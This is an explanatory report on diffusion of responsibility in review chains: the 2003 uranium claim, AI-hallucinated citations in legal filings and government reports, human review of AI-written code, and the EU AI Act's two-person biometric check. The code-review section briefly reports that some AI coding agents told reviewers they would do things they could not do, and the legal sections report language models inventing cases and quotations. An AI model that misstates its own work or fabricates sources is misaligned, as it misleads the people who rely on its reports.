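Thompson's causal test hardly separates these people, because almost any of them could have had the sentence removed by objecting, as is typical in a clearance chain. They differ more in what they knew or should have known. Hadley and Tenet have the weakest excuses, since they had settled the same question between them in October. Foley has a better excuse for believing the claim, but he should probably have known that the rest of his agency had argued against it. If Gibson's account is right, Joseph also knew more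 than the October memos indicate.

Most of these people review other people's work, and focusing on them can mean overlooking the person who proposed the words. In a speech in the Congressional Record (2003), a senator complained that someone on the White House staff had proposed the claim again after the CIA's warning. Bartlett said the drafters had included it without a specific request from anyone.

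On July 11, Tenet accepted responsibility for the CIA's approval. On July 22, Hadley said he had failed in his duty to check the speech, and that Rice also felt personally responsible. Bartlett would say only that Bush was responsible for his decisions and his case for war. On July 30, Bush told reporters he took personal responsibility for everything he said. None of the four lost their job over the sentence, and in 2005 Rice became secretary of state and Hadley took her old post. This fits Thompson's point about ritual, although the officials also gave a fairly detailed account of what went wrong.

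Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, developed the argument in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998). He compared four ways of assigning blame in a complex organisation: blaming the organisation, those at the top, every member equally, or each individual according to their contribution. He generally preferred the last, but only if employees can refuse an improper order or report it without ruining their careers. He also described a paradox in which each person's sense of responsibility shrinks as more people share it. This resembles the diffusion of responsibility that psychologists found in bystanders.

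One objection to judging individuals is that nobody may be seriously at fault. If ten officials each make a small, understandable mistake, their combined blame can seem far too little for the resulting harm. Ibo van de Poel and other philosophers of technology have defined the problem of many hands as this gap, in which a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is. Bovens also recognised the practical difficulty that outsiders can rarely find out who did what. In the uranium case, a Senate committee with access to the witnesses couldn't establish who had started the phone call between Foley and Joseph.

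Fear of blame can also lead an official to ask more offices to clear a document, so that nobody can single out one person if it proves wrong. In a 2014 article, Thompson put more weight on making particular people responsible for the design of the process itself. Under this approach, investigators would ask who should have made sure that reviewers in January could see the CIA's objections from October. Nobody at the White House seems to have had that job.

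### Redundancy in government

Martin Landau, an American political scientist, defended overlapping government offices, which administrative reformers have long treated as waste, in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He applied the engineers' case for spare parts to government, arguing that without duplication it depends on every office doing its job. He cited the American constitution's two legislative chambers, separate branches and federal system as deliberate redundancy. His argument, like the engineers', depends on the parts failing independently.

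The uranium case partly supports Landau. The State Department's intelligence bureau duplicated much of the CIA's work, and here the duplication was useful. On January 13, 2003, one of the bureau's analysts emailed colleagues in other agencies that the supposed purchase agreement was probably a hoax. But the government didn't use this second opinion when clearing the speech two weeks later. Joseph and Foley settled the sentence, and Foley's centre had not yet reached the analyst's conclusion.

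In a clearance chain, every office with a right to object adds a chance to stop a bad document, but also a chance to stop or delay a good one. Landau's spare parts differ because only one has to work. In the early 1990s, the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann used this distinction to analyse NASA's decisions before the Challenger disaster.

In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003), Michael Ting added the possibility that agencies rely on each other. In his model, a political leader assigns the same task to one or more agencies, which have their own policy preferences and decide whether to make an effort. A second agency helps most when neither shares the leader's aims, because it raises the chance that at least one will act. An agency that does share the leader's aims would work hard alone, but adding others can tempt it to leave the work to them, so several agencies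 can do worse than one.

Ting's result resembles Sagan's warning about extra guards, but it depends on motives as well as numbers. For clearance, it suggests that a second office helps most when the drafting office has a reason to overlook the problem. White House speechwriters wanted a persuasive case against Iraq, so an outside check on their facts was useful. A second check by a team that already cares about accuracy is more likely to weaken the first. However, the model describes agencies that produce a result, and nobody has tested it on people who review speeches.

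### The price of clearance and the case for one owner

Clearance brings in knowledge that a drafter lacks, keeps departments from contradicting each other, and protects the government from legal trouble and the release of secrets. In January 2003 it kept classified information out of the address, because Foley and Joseph made sure that the text cited a public document. Earlier reviews had also kept the uranium claim out of the Cincinnati speech and, if Gibson and Miscik are right, out of two others. Abolishing clearance because of this failure would have meant losing these benefits too.

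The main drawback is delay. If eight offices each take three days, a file that goes to them in turn needs 24 days. Sending copies to all eight at once cuts that to three, but clearance still has to wait for the slowest office. If each office has a 95% chance of answering on time, the chance that all eight do is only about 66%. According to both the 1977 and 2023 procedures, too many clearances can be as bad as no coordination at all.

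Good measurements of these delays are scarce. The Foreign Service Journal reported in 2014 that neither of the two State Department bureaus that reviewed employees' private writings kept to the 30-day limit, though they often tried to. The classic study of delay, Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), examines a federal jobs programme in Oakland, California, rather than a document. They counted 70 separate agreements that the programme had needed. Even if each agreement has a 99% chance of success, the chance of getting all 70 is slightly less than half. Elinor Bowen later pointed out that this estimate is too low, because officials can try again after a refusal and one agreement often makes the next more likely.

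To limit the burden, the State Department names one action office and takes clearance from only one person in each clearing office. Its current procedures also call for keeping multiple clearances within a bureau to a minimum. But they widen consultation by requiring the action office to tell the approving and clearing officers if an office with a side interest dissents. Under the 1977 version, the action office could ignore such an office's advice. Neither version limits the number of clearing offices.

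Britain has tried to make it clearer who is responsible for large government projects by giving each one a "senior responsible owner". Since 2014, the owners of the biggest projects have answered directly to parliamentary committees for how they carry them out. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee has often complained that owners change before their projects finish, which makes it hard to hold anyone responsible for the whole project. This reform also applies to projects, and nobody seems to have measured whether naming one owner makes official documents more accurate.

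The same CIA official coordinated the agency's comments on the Cincinnati speech and on Powell's address to the United Nations, and neither speech included the uranium claim. The State of the Union did include it, and nobody could say who the CIA's coordinator for that speech was, or whether there was one. With only three speeches, this could be a coincidence. Powell also had a strong personal interest in accuracy and spent several days at CIA headquarters going through his text with analysts.

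That review removed several claims that rested on a single uncorroborated source. Powell still told the United Nations that Iraq had chemical weapons stocks and mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and inspectors found neither after the invasion. The analysts who checked his speech had believed both claims.

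## AI-drafted court filings and government reports that passed review

Lawyers and officials who draft with AI may cite sources that don't exist, because a language model can invent a convincing case name, page number or quotation. These inventions, called hallucinations, often read well, so a reviewer usually has to look up the source to detect one.

An invented source gets through review when someone checks it and misses the error, when the person assigned to check it doesn't, or when nobody was assigned. If the check missed the error, the organisation needs another reviewer or a different method. If the reviewer skipped the check, they need more time or a requirement to show that they did it. If nobody was assigned, the organisation has to assign someone.

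### Sullivan & Cromwell's emergency motion

On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in the federal bankruptcy court in New York for liquidators from the British Virgin Islands, who were trying to trace the assets of companies linked to the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. According to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026), the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed legal authorities and cited a case that didn't exist.

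Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) apologised in a letter to Judge Martin Glenn on April 18 and listed its corrections. Andrew Dietderich, the partner who signed the letter, had learned of the errors two days earlier. Many of the corrections concern real court decisions that the motion cited with wrong page numbers, dates or quotations. A reviewer who only confirmed that each case existed would have missed these errors.

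The firm also deleted a statement that section 1519(b) of the Bankruptcy Code allows a court to grant relief "on an ex parte basis" (without first hearing the other side). According to Glenn's *Memorandum Opinion Granting Provisional Relief*, the opponents had objected that the Code doesn't say this. Anyone could have checked the quotation against the statute in a minute or two.

Press counts of the errors differ. The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026) reports around three dozen, while The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court* reports 42 in the motion. Sullivan & Cromwell's list of corrections has 42 entries, but only 21 concern the motion. The other 21 correct five other documents in the case, and the firm didn't believe AI had caused those errors.

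### Whether the firm's reviewers missed the errors or skipped the check

Sullivan & Cromwell had two safeguards, a set of rules for using AI and an ordinary review of legal citations. Lawyers had to complete two training modules before using AI tools, and were trained to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to independently check every citation and answer from an AI program. Sullivan & Cromwell admitted that its lawyers hadn't followed the AI rules for this motion, so the lawyer who used AI skipped at least part of the checking they were responsible for.

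The letter is less clear about the ordinary citation review, which "did not identify" the AI errors or other errors that seem to have been at least partly manual. This wording suggests that someone did the review and missed the errors, but it could also describe a review that was only partly done. Bloomberg Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Apologizes to Judge for AI Hallucinations* (2026) took it to mean that the firm hadn't properly reviewed the citations. Dietderich didn't name the drafter or the reviewer, or explain what the reviewer did.

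The review seems more likely to have been skipped or very light, since a reviewer who opened every source would hardly overlook a nonexistent case. The 21 entries don't show how many errors the review caught, because the reviewer may have removed others before filing. But a reviewer who had already found several invented quotations would presumably have checked the rest carefully. The 21 corrections to the other documents also suggest that the firm's citation checking was weak even where AI wasn't involved.

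Ignorance of the risk is a poor explanation for Sullivan & Cromwell's errors. Lat points out in *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* that the firm advises OpenAI on the safe deployment of AI. He also blames a junior lawyer, but this is a guess.

The liquidators got what they wanted despite the errors. On April 22, Glenn allowed them to look for records at American banks (Russ, 2026, *Prince Global Liquidators Get OK To Hunt US Bank Records*). His written opinion granted the corrected motion. In June he formally recognised the British Virgin Islands proceedings, and a week later he narrowed an injunction against related companies (Jakubowski, 2026).

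### Lacey v. State Farm: three lawyers who relied on each other

Far more is known about a brief from April 2025, because the lawyers had to explain under oath how they prepared it. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Jacquelyn Lacey in her suit against the insurer State Farm. A retired judge, Michael Wilner, was handling a dispute over which documents State Farm could withhold. The US District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published his order with the lawyers' declarations.

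Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was busy preparing for a trial. He used three AI tools, two of them made for lawyers, to research an outline, and emailed it to K&L Gates on April 9 without mentioning AI. Keian Vahedy, an associate there, used the outline to write the brief. Lawyers at both firms commented on drafts before Ellis George filed the brief on April 14. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases didn't exist.

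| Lawyer | Part in the brief | What he believed about the citations |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland, Ellis George | Wrote the outline, commented on drafts and signed the brief | The lawyers drafting the brief would check them |
| Vahedy, K&L Gates | Wrote the draft and checked the cases he had found himself | Copeland's had already been checked |
| Ryan Keech, a partner at K&L Gates | Made general comments | The final preparation for filing would include a check |

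Vahedy relied on a check before his work, while Copeland and Keech relied on checks after theirs. Wilner concluded that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the research in the outline. An associate at Ellis George also worked on the revisions, but the order does not come with a declaration from her.

Each of these beliefs was reasonable enough on its own. Vahedy had worked at Ellis George and knew its standards. Copeland had sent rough notes to people who were going to do their own research. Keech knew that Copeland's firm had taken responsibility for finalising and filing the brief. But nobody asked whether anyone had looked up the cases, and asking once would probably have revealed that no one had.

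No one on the team was assigned to check the outline's citations. Under federal rules, however, a lawyer who signs a brief certifies that its legal arguments rest on a reasonable inquiry, and Copeland signed without making the check this required of him. The firms could have named a person to check the citations, or Copeland could have refused to sign until he knew who had done it.

Wilner found no reason to doubt the lawyers' sworn statements, although they had a motive to describe the problem as a misunderstanding rather than neglect. All three men also admitted fault. Vahedy accepted that he should have checked the cases from the outline as well as his own.

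K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they had been trained, and neither Keech nor Vahedy had access. This didn't protect the firm, because the AI-generated research arrived in an email from a trusted colleague at another organization. A firm that restricts who may use AI also needs a rule about checking text from outside.

### A correction limited to the errors the judge had noticed

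The lawyers had a second chance to catch the errors on the afternoon of April 14, when Wilner emailed them that he couldn't find one of the cases or a long quotation attributed to another. Copeland sent replacements, Vahedy confirmed that these were accurate, and the firms filed a new version about two hours after Wilner's message. It still contained about half a dozen AI errors, including the other nonexistent case.

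In this case someone did check, but only the two citations that Wilner had questioned. Keech later said he had thought the problem was probably limited to those two and came from formatting and filing difficulties. An invented quotation is a reason to check the rest of the document, because whatever produced it may have produced others.

Wilner then ordered Copeland or Keech to check every citation personally. Within three days, Copeland, Keech and Vahedy had each gone through the brief, and their declarations listed the same ten citations to correct, some only for a wrong page number. The lists weren't independent, since Copeland had compared his findings with his colleagues'. Still, they show that these lawyers could find the errors once they looked up the sources, so more training in how to spot a false citation would have made little difference.

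Wilner called the episode a "collective debacle". He struck out the briefs, refused the documents Lacey had asked for, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, but he didn't penalise any lawyer individually. This resembles the problem of many hands in government, but here the investigator knew fairly precisely what each person had done.

### Reliance inside one firm and on local lawyers

Johnson v. Dunn (2025), a prisoner's lawsuit in Alabama, involved similar reliance within a single firm, Butler Snow. One lawyer added citations from ChatGPT to a colleague's draft motions without verifying them. The colleague filed the motions without checking the additions, and the head of their practice group, whose name was also on the motions, missed the errors too. The prisoner's lawyers found the errors. Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded the three Butler Snow lawyers and removed them from the case. None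 of the three had checked the citations, though each had a professional duty to make sure that a filing under his name cited real law.

American courts often require lawyers from other states to work with a local one. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge in a Delaware case found three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The local lawyer, who was not sanctioned, had a duty to check the brief but received it at the last minute and may not have had time. That lawyer still took responsibility for the errors.

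### Government reports with invented references

South Africa withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026 after at least six of its 67 references turned out to be fabricated. A reviewer could have discovered the problem by checking a random sample. If exactly six were fabricated, checking ten references would have given a 64% chance of finding at least one, and checking 20 would have raised that to 89%. In Lacey's brief, where a third of the citations were wrong, checking five at random would have given an 89% chance.

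South African ministers normally take a draft policy to the Cabinet before publishing it for comment. The Cabinet decides whether the government supports the policy, and ministers can't be expected to look up journal articles. The false references alone don't show whether officials checked the references and missed the errors, skipped the check or were never assigned it. To find out, investigators would need to know who compiled the references and who was responsible for quality assurance.

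In 2025, Deloitte repaid part of its fee for a report to the Australian government on the welfare system. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and misquoted a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, became suspicious because it credited a law professor he knew of with a book outside her field. He could recognise this error from his own knowledge, but most reviewers at Deloitte or in the government would have had to look the book up, and we can't tell from the published errors whether anyone tried.

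The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had a similar problem. Outside researchers found that some footnotes in its reports linked to web pages that didn't exist. Testing a link takes seconds and needs no expertise, so reviewers more likely skipped the check, or were never assigned it, than checked carefully and missed the bad links. But a page can also disappear after an author cites it, so a dead link is weaker evidence of a hallucination than a citation to a book that never existed.

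### Why outsiders found what insiders had missed

Outsiders often have to open the sources to do their own work. Wilner, for example, found the arguments in Lacey's brief persuasive and looked up the decisions to learn more. An opposing lawyer has to read a case to argue that it doesn't apply, and benefits if the case turns out to be fake. Insiders who review a draft can do much of their work from the draft alone. Keech could comment on the brief's request and its factual examples without opening any of the cases.

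Reviewers get little warning of a false citation from reading the page, because the citation can support a correct statement. Lacey's lawyers pointed out that their brief stated no law incorrectly, and Wilner agreed that the hallucinations weren't far off. A legal expert may therefore be reassured by an invented case that says what a real one would. Someone who looks up the case in a legal database doesn't need to judge whether it sounds right. Citibank's staff similarly found the Revlon error by comparing the payment with a separate record.

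Outsiders also have less reason to trust the drafter. Vahedy relied on the outline partly because he respected Copeland and his firm. State Farm's lawyers would have had no such reason to trust it, but both sides filed their briefs at the same time, so State Farm had no chance to answer Lacey's.

Outsiders are probably not simply better reviewers. Boies Schiller caught errors by Sullivan & Cromwell, its opponent, but it had made AI errors in a filing of its own the year before and later failed to catch some in a filing by another firm on its own side, according to Lat.

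Published reports also have many more outside readers than inside reviewers. If 200 outsiders read a report and each has a 1% chance of looking up a particular false reference, the chance that at least one does is 87%. Three insiders who each look up half the references, chosen independently, have about the same chance of catching it. Outsiders can therefore find an error that several insiders missed, even if the typical outsider checks almost none of the references.

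### Why public failures can't show how often review works

Every error described here became public because internal checks failed to catch it. If a reviewer at a law firm deletes an invented case before filing, the court never hears about it. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of hallucinated legal citations, which The Global Legal Post put at 1,334 cases in April 2026. That is enough to show that the problem is common, but calculating how often review fails also requires knowing how many documents contained such errors before review.

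The table shows two invented situations that would leave the same public record.

| | Strong internal review | Weak internal review |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an invented citation | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Caught before filing | 9,500 | 500 |
| Filed with the error | 500 | 500 |
| Noticed by an outsider and made public | 200 | 200 |
| Share caught by internal review | 95% | 50% |

In both situations, the public would see 200 failures and no successes. The record also leaves out the 300 filings whose errors nobody noticed. These may differ from the known failures, since an opponent is more likely to look up an invented case when the dispute is important.

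The public cases also give limited evidence of why reviews fail. The evidence that nobody was assigned to check Lacey's brief is unusually good because Wilner demanded sworn statements. Sullivan & Cromwell described its review in a few sentences, and many other organisations explain even less. Unassigned checks may therefore be more common than the public cases suggest, or Lacey's lawyers may have been unusual. A law firm could learn more about its own review by recording both the false citations its reviewers remove before filing and those outsiders find later.

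## Code review at Meta and the review of AI-written code

Software companies record every code review, including those where nothing went wrong, so researchers can study thousands of ordinary reviews instead of a few public failures.

In code review, a programmer proposes a change, at least one colleague approves it, and the programmer merges it into the shared code. Many companies call the proposal a pull request. The reviewer sees which lines were added or removed, often with automated test results, and can comment, ask for corrections or approve. A reviewer might notice that a new refund function pays customers twice if they click twice. The review is sequential and primed because the reviewer starts from the author's finished code and explanation.

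### Asking a team or naming one person

At Meta, the author of a code change can send it for review to named colleagues or to a whole team. Everyone on the team is notified, but only one person has to accept the change. Authors often choose a team because they don't know who the best reviewer is or don't mind who does the review. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that assigning reviews to teams slowed them down because each member expected someone else to respond, as in the bystander experiment where students overheard a seizure.

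They tested this in spring 2023 with 12,500 authors, randomly split into two equal groups. When an author in one group sent a change only to a team, the software also named one reviewer, picked at random from the three people it ranked as most suitable. It did not do this for the other group.

Naming a reviewer cut the time in review by 11.6%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Time in review includes the wait for a reviewer but not the time the author spends reworking the change. One developer worried that named reviewers would neglect other work, so the researchers looked at changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant slowdown. Meta then began naming a reviewer for all changes sent only to a team.

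The researchers checked how long reviewers looked at each change, to make sure that named reviewers weren't approving without reading, and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.37). This is mildly reassuring, but they didn't measure how many defects reviewers caught, and in the circuit-board experiment with the robot, people spent as long as usual on each image and still seemed to miss more.

The trial also doesn't prove that a sense of responsibility caused the gain. The software named people who already reviewed a lot and knew the work of the code's author, and who might have responded faster anyway. Naming a team member entirely at random would have separated the two explanations. The distinction hardly matters to a manager, since naming a suitable person takes little effort and worked.

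The best predictor of who would review a change was how long a person had spent looking at the same author's earlier changes. This was a much better predictor than whether the person had worked on the files being changed. A reviewer who knows the author's work can understand a change quickly, but may also share the author's mistaken beliefs, like the Citibank colleagues who approved the Revlon payment.

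### Why spreading the work is difficult

In another trial, with 28,000 code authors, Rigby and colleagues tried to relieve Meta's busiest reviewers. The software ranked five suitable reviewers for each change, placing those who had recently spent the most time reviewing lower on the list. Calculations from past reviews suggested that the top-ranked reviewer's workload would be 73% lower than before, but in the live trial it was only 18% lower.

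The calculations had assumed that authors would accept the new ranking. In practice, authors skipped less busy reviewers who lacked the right knowledge and picked someone further down the list. They chose the first name for 20% of changes, compared with 30% under the old ranking. Reviews didn't get significantly faster or slower. A company can therefore move some review work to people with time to spare, but not much if few people understand the code.

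### What happened when AI doubled the number of changes

This shortage matters more when AI helps authors write code faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per person within a year. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

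The average active developer submitted 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI probably didn't cause all of this increase. When the researchers compared developers with colleagues in the same months, they attributed a rise by a factor of about 1.5 to AI. Reviewers had to handle the whole increase. Meta had also gained developers, so total changes rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of only 1.5.

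The table converts the company's percentages into numbers of changes, starting from 100 in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes submitted | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person reviewed it without commenting | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. He et al. report that the load per reviewer (total changes divided by the number of reviewers) doubled. If we count only changes that a person reviewed, the load rose about 1.6-fold. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, so most of the extra work went into approvals without comment.

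Automated reviewers took on much of the remaining review. The share of changes reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. This could introduce common-mode errors. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) points out that an AI author and an AI reviewer may have the same blind spots if they rely on related models or training data. Its data can't be used to measure how often this happens because they don't record which models were involved or where the real defects were.

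A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. At Meta, changes with an AI label received about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after allowing for size. They also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge. Reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than other code. They had more code of every kind to review, and a growing share of changes never reached them.

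### What a flat revert rate can show

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one caused trouble. At He's company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes, even as human review became less common. This is good evidence that the company wasn't suddenly merging many obviously broken changes.

The revert rate is much weaker evidence of how well reviewers were catching defects, because engineers revert a change only after someone notices the problem. Suppose reviewers used to let through 50 bad changes in every 1,000, and engineers later noticed and reverted 20 of them. If reviewers now let through 100 and engineers notice only a fifth, they still revert 20. The revert rate is the same, but 80 bad changes remain instead of 30. Engineers may notice a smaller share of bad changes when fewer people read the code.

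Engineers also often repair a defect with a new change instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times with heavy AI use, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. The additional fixes might address old bugs that developers now had time to fix, or new ones that AI had introduced. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's bug reports. They found that authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain can take much longer than that to cause problems.

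The merge rate is even less informative. If reviewers become more lenient, they merge more bad changes, which raises the rate. The rate gradually fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but the share of changes that were never merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more changes, or authors may have abandoned more drafts because AI made them easy to produce.

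### How carefully people review AI-written code

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 changes by AI agents in fairly popular projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. That figure can give a misleading impression of neglect, because many projects review little of anything. It is fairer to compare AI-written and human-written changes within the same projects.

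| In the same projects | AI-written changes | Human-written changes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changes | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| At least one person took part in the review | 30% | 31% |
| Human review comments per 100 changes | 43 | 74 |

People took part in reviewing about the same share of AI-written changes as of other changes, but wrote far fewer review comments on the AI-written ones. The last row leaves out commands to AI agents, such as an instruction to fix a failed test, which made up 26% of human comments on AI-written changes and under 2% of those on other changes. Some reviewers may have read the code carefully and then told the agent what to fix, so the gap in comments probably exaggerates the difference in how carefully people reviewed. The row also includes remarks as slight as "thanks". Reviewers who read a change without writing anything don't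 appear in the data.

More discussion doesn't necessarily produce more corrections. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more comments over AI-written code than over human-written code. But only 17.5% of the reviews of AI-written code led to a related code change without further discussion, compared with 47.6% for human-written code. Some AI agents wrote that they would do things they couldn't do.

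In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software professionals as they reviewed four short files, all written by people. Some passages were labelled as AI-generated, and each passage had the label for some participants but not for others. Any difference therefore came from what reviewers believed about the code, not from the code itself.

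Reviewers looked longer at passages labelled as AI-written. They spent about 15 seconds (60%) longer on one complex 25-line passage. Many said they had read the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eyes moved across it in jumps of the same length, which suggests that they didn't read it in finer detail. The label also included the instruction supposedly given to the AI, so reviewers may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with it. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't score how many each person found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

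In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), most of the 239 practitioners surveyed said they initially trusted AI-written changes less, but they described largely the same checks as for human-written ones. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 51% of developers said it was hard to spot problems in AI-written code that looked plausible, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the volume. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and the eye-tracking experiment shows that what people believe they do can differ from what they actually do.

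Reviewers may also have good reason to be brief. *AI builds, We Analyze* (2026) covers 387 AI-written changes to build files, which tell a computer how to assemble a program. Developers merged 61% of them, mostly straight after the automated tests passed and often with no comment beyond "looks good to me". A long human review adds little when a mistake would make the tests fail, but the tests may well pass if the mistake only weakens security.

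### When an extra senior approval is worth the time

Half of the 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* required additional human review for high-risk changes, but only 21% relied on another developer when reviewing AI-written code in general.

An extra approver helps most when they know something the author and first reviewer don't. For example, a senior engineer may remember that renaming a column will break an old billing program that reads the table. An AI tool without that knowledge can write code that looks correct, and a junior reviewer can read every line and still approve it. A second junior reviewer would probably miss the problem too.

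The extra reviewing falls on senior engineers, who have the least time to spare. Suppose 40 engineers each submit 20 AI-written changes a month, and one of eight senior engineers must spend 15 minutes reviewing each change. That adds 25 hours of reviewing a month for each senior engineer, or 50 hours if AI doubles the number of changes. A senior engineer who doesn't have 50 hours will read faster or keep people waiting. At He's company, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented human review took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge, and at least 114 hours at its peak.

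If the rule covers only the riskiest tenth of changes, the 50 hours fall to five. A rule covering all AI-written code would barely reduce the work, because about 90% of changes at the company in He's study had an AI label by the end of the study. Managers would also need to know which changes AI helped write. The company's tool logs showed no AI use by 113 of the developers, but 36 of them had submitted at least one change with the AI label. Managers can more easily tell whether a change affects payments, passwords or customer records, where a mistake is serious whether a person or an AI made it.

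The first reviewer may also read less carefully if a senior colleague will review the code afterwards, though the laboratory evidence for this is mixed. A request sent to all the senior engineers at once may go unanswered, like the team requests at Meta, so it makes sense to name one of them.

None of these studies measured how many defects an extra senior approver catches. A large company could measure this with a trial like Meta's by planting known defects in test copies of risky changes, sending a random half of the copies to a second, senior reviewer, and counting the defects left in each half. The first reviewers would have to know in advance which copies would get a second review.

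## The EU rule that two people verify a biometric match

Companies decide how many people should review AI-written code, but the European Union's AI Act will set a legal minimum for checking biometric matches. Suppose a camera at a football ground matches a spectator's face to a list of banned fans. Article 14(5) of the Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, forbids the operator to act on the match until it has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" who are competent, trained and authorised to do so. "Natural persons" are human beings, so a second algorithm doesn't count.

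The rule covers remote biometric identification, in which software compares people's faces, voices or other bodily features with a database, usually at a distance and without their active involvement. The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, excludes systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be (Lewis Silkin, 2026), so the rule doesn't cover a passport gate that only compares a traveller with their own passport.

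The Act exempts some tools that merely prepare a human decision from the high-risk rules, but a supplier probably couldn't claim this exemption for software that proposes biometric matches. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), a tool that produces a specific recommendation about a case isn't preparatory, and a proposed match looks like such a recommendation.

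### Who is exempt and when the rule starts

The two-person requirement doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exemption must come from a law, so an officer can't claim it on the spot. A small border post may have only one officer on duty at night, which is a practical reason for an exemption. But a false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, which is far more serious than the football fan missing a game. Other provisions of the Act still forbid police to make a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output.

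The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for systems listed in Annex III. Systems on the market or in use before that date come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change. A private football ground that installs a system in November 2027 might never need a second verifier.

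### What "separately" requires

Article 14(5) requires at least two different people to each verify the match. Two colleagues who look at the same screen and agree on an answer would probably not meet this requirement. But the reviewers don't have to work at different times, and the rule allows the second to see the first one's verdict.

The Act's recitals, or explanatory notes, guide its interpretation but aren't binding. Under *Recital 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the person operating the system. The requirement should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it can be enough for the system to log each person's verification automatically.

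According to the text of the Act on ai-act-law.eu, the log must identify the people who verified the result and record when the system was in use, the database it searched and the input that produced the match. The required minimum doesn't include how long each person looked or whether the second knew the first one's answer. An inspector could therefore confirm from the log that two people took part, but not that they judged independently.

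A stricter reading has a good argument behind it. "At least two natural persons" already requires two people, so "separately" must add something, and the Act also requires human oversight to be effective. But lawmakers who wanted blind checks could easily have said so, and a lighter procedure better fits the recital's aim of avoiding delay. Each verifier probably has to make their own comparison, but the Act doesn't clearly require that neither knows the other's verdict.

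Official guidance may settle this. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Commission's May 2026 draft covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on complying with the obligations will follow. The European standards body CEN is also consulting on a logging standard, *AI trustworthiness framework*, which has a clause on the people who review biometric matches. If the EU formally adopts that standard as a reference, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

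Legal commentary has focused on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The Act requires suppliers to enable the people overseeing a system to stay aware of this tendency. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness is enough and point out that a single decision rarely proves bias. They suggest that experts could check the time stamps of decisions for signs of inattention.

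*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with experiments that measure whether overseers catch errors. It reprints Article 14(5) without discussing it, but the rule illustrates the difference well. An auditor can easily check for two signatures, but would have to show the verifiers known false matches to find out how many they reject.

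### How often people misjudge strangers' faces

The rule relies on people being able to recognise a false match. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that average accuracy in laboratory tests of matching unfamiliar faces often ranges from 60% to 90%, where guessing would normally score 50%. Accuracy is this low even though people usually see both images at once, in good quality and often with no time limit. In earlier studies, people averaged about 75% on each of the two tests used in *Face matching and metacognition*.

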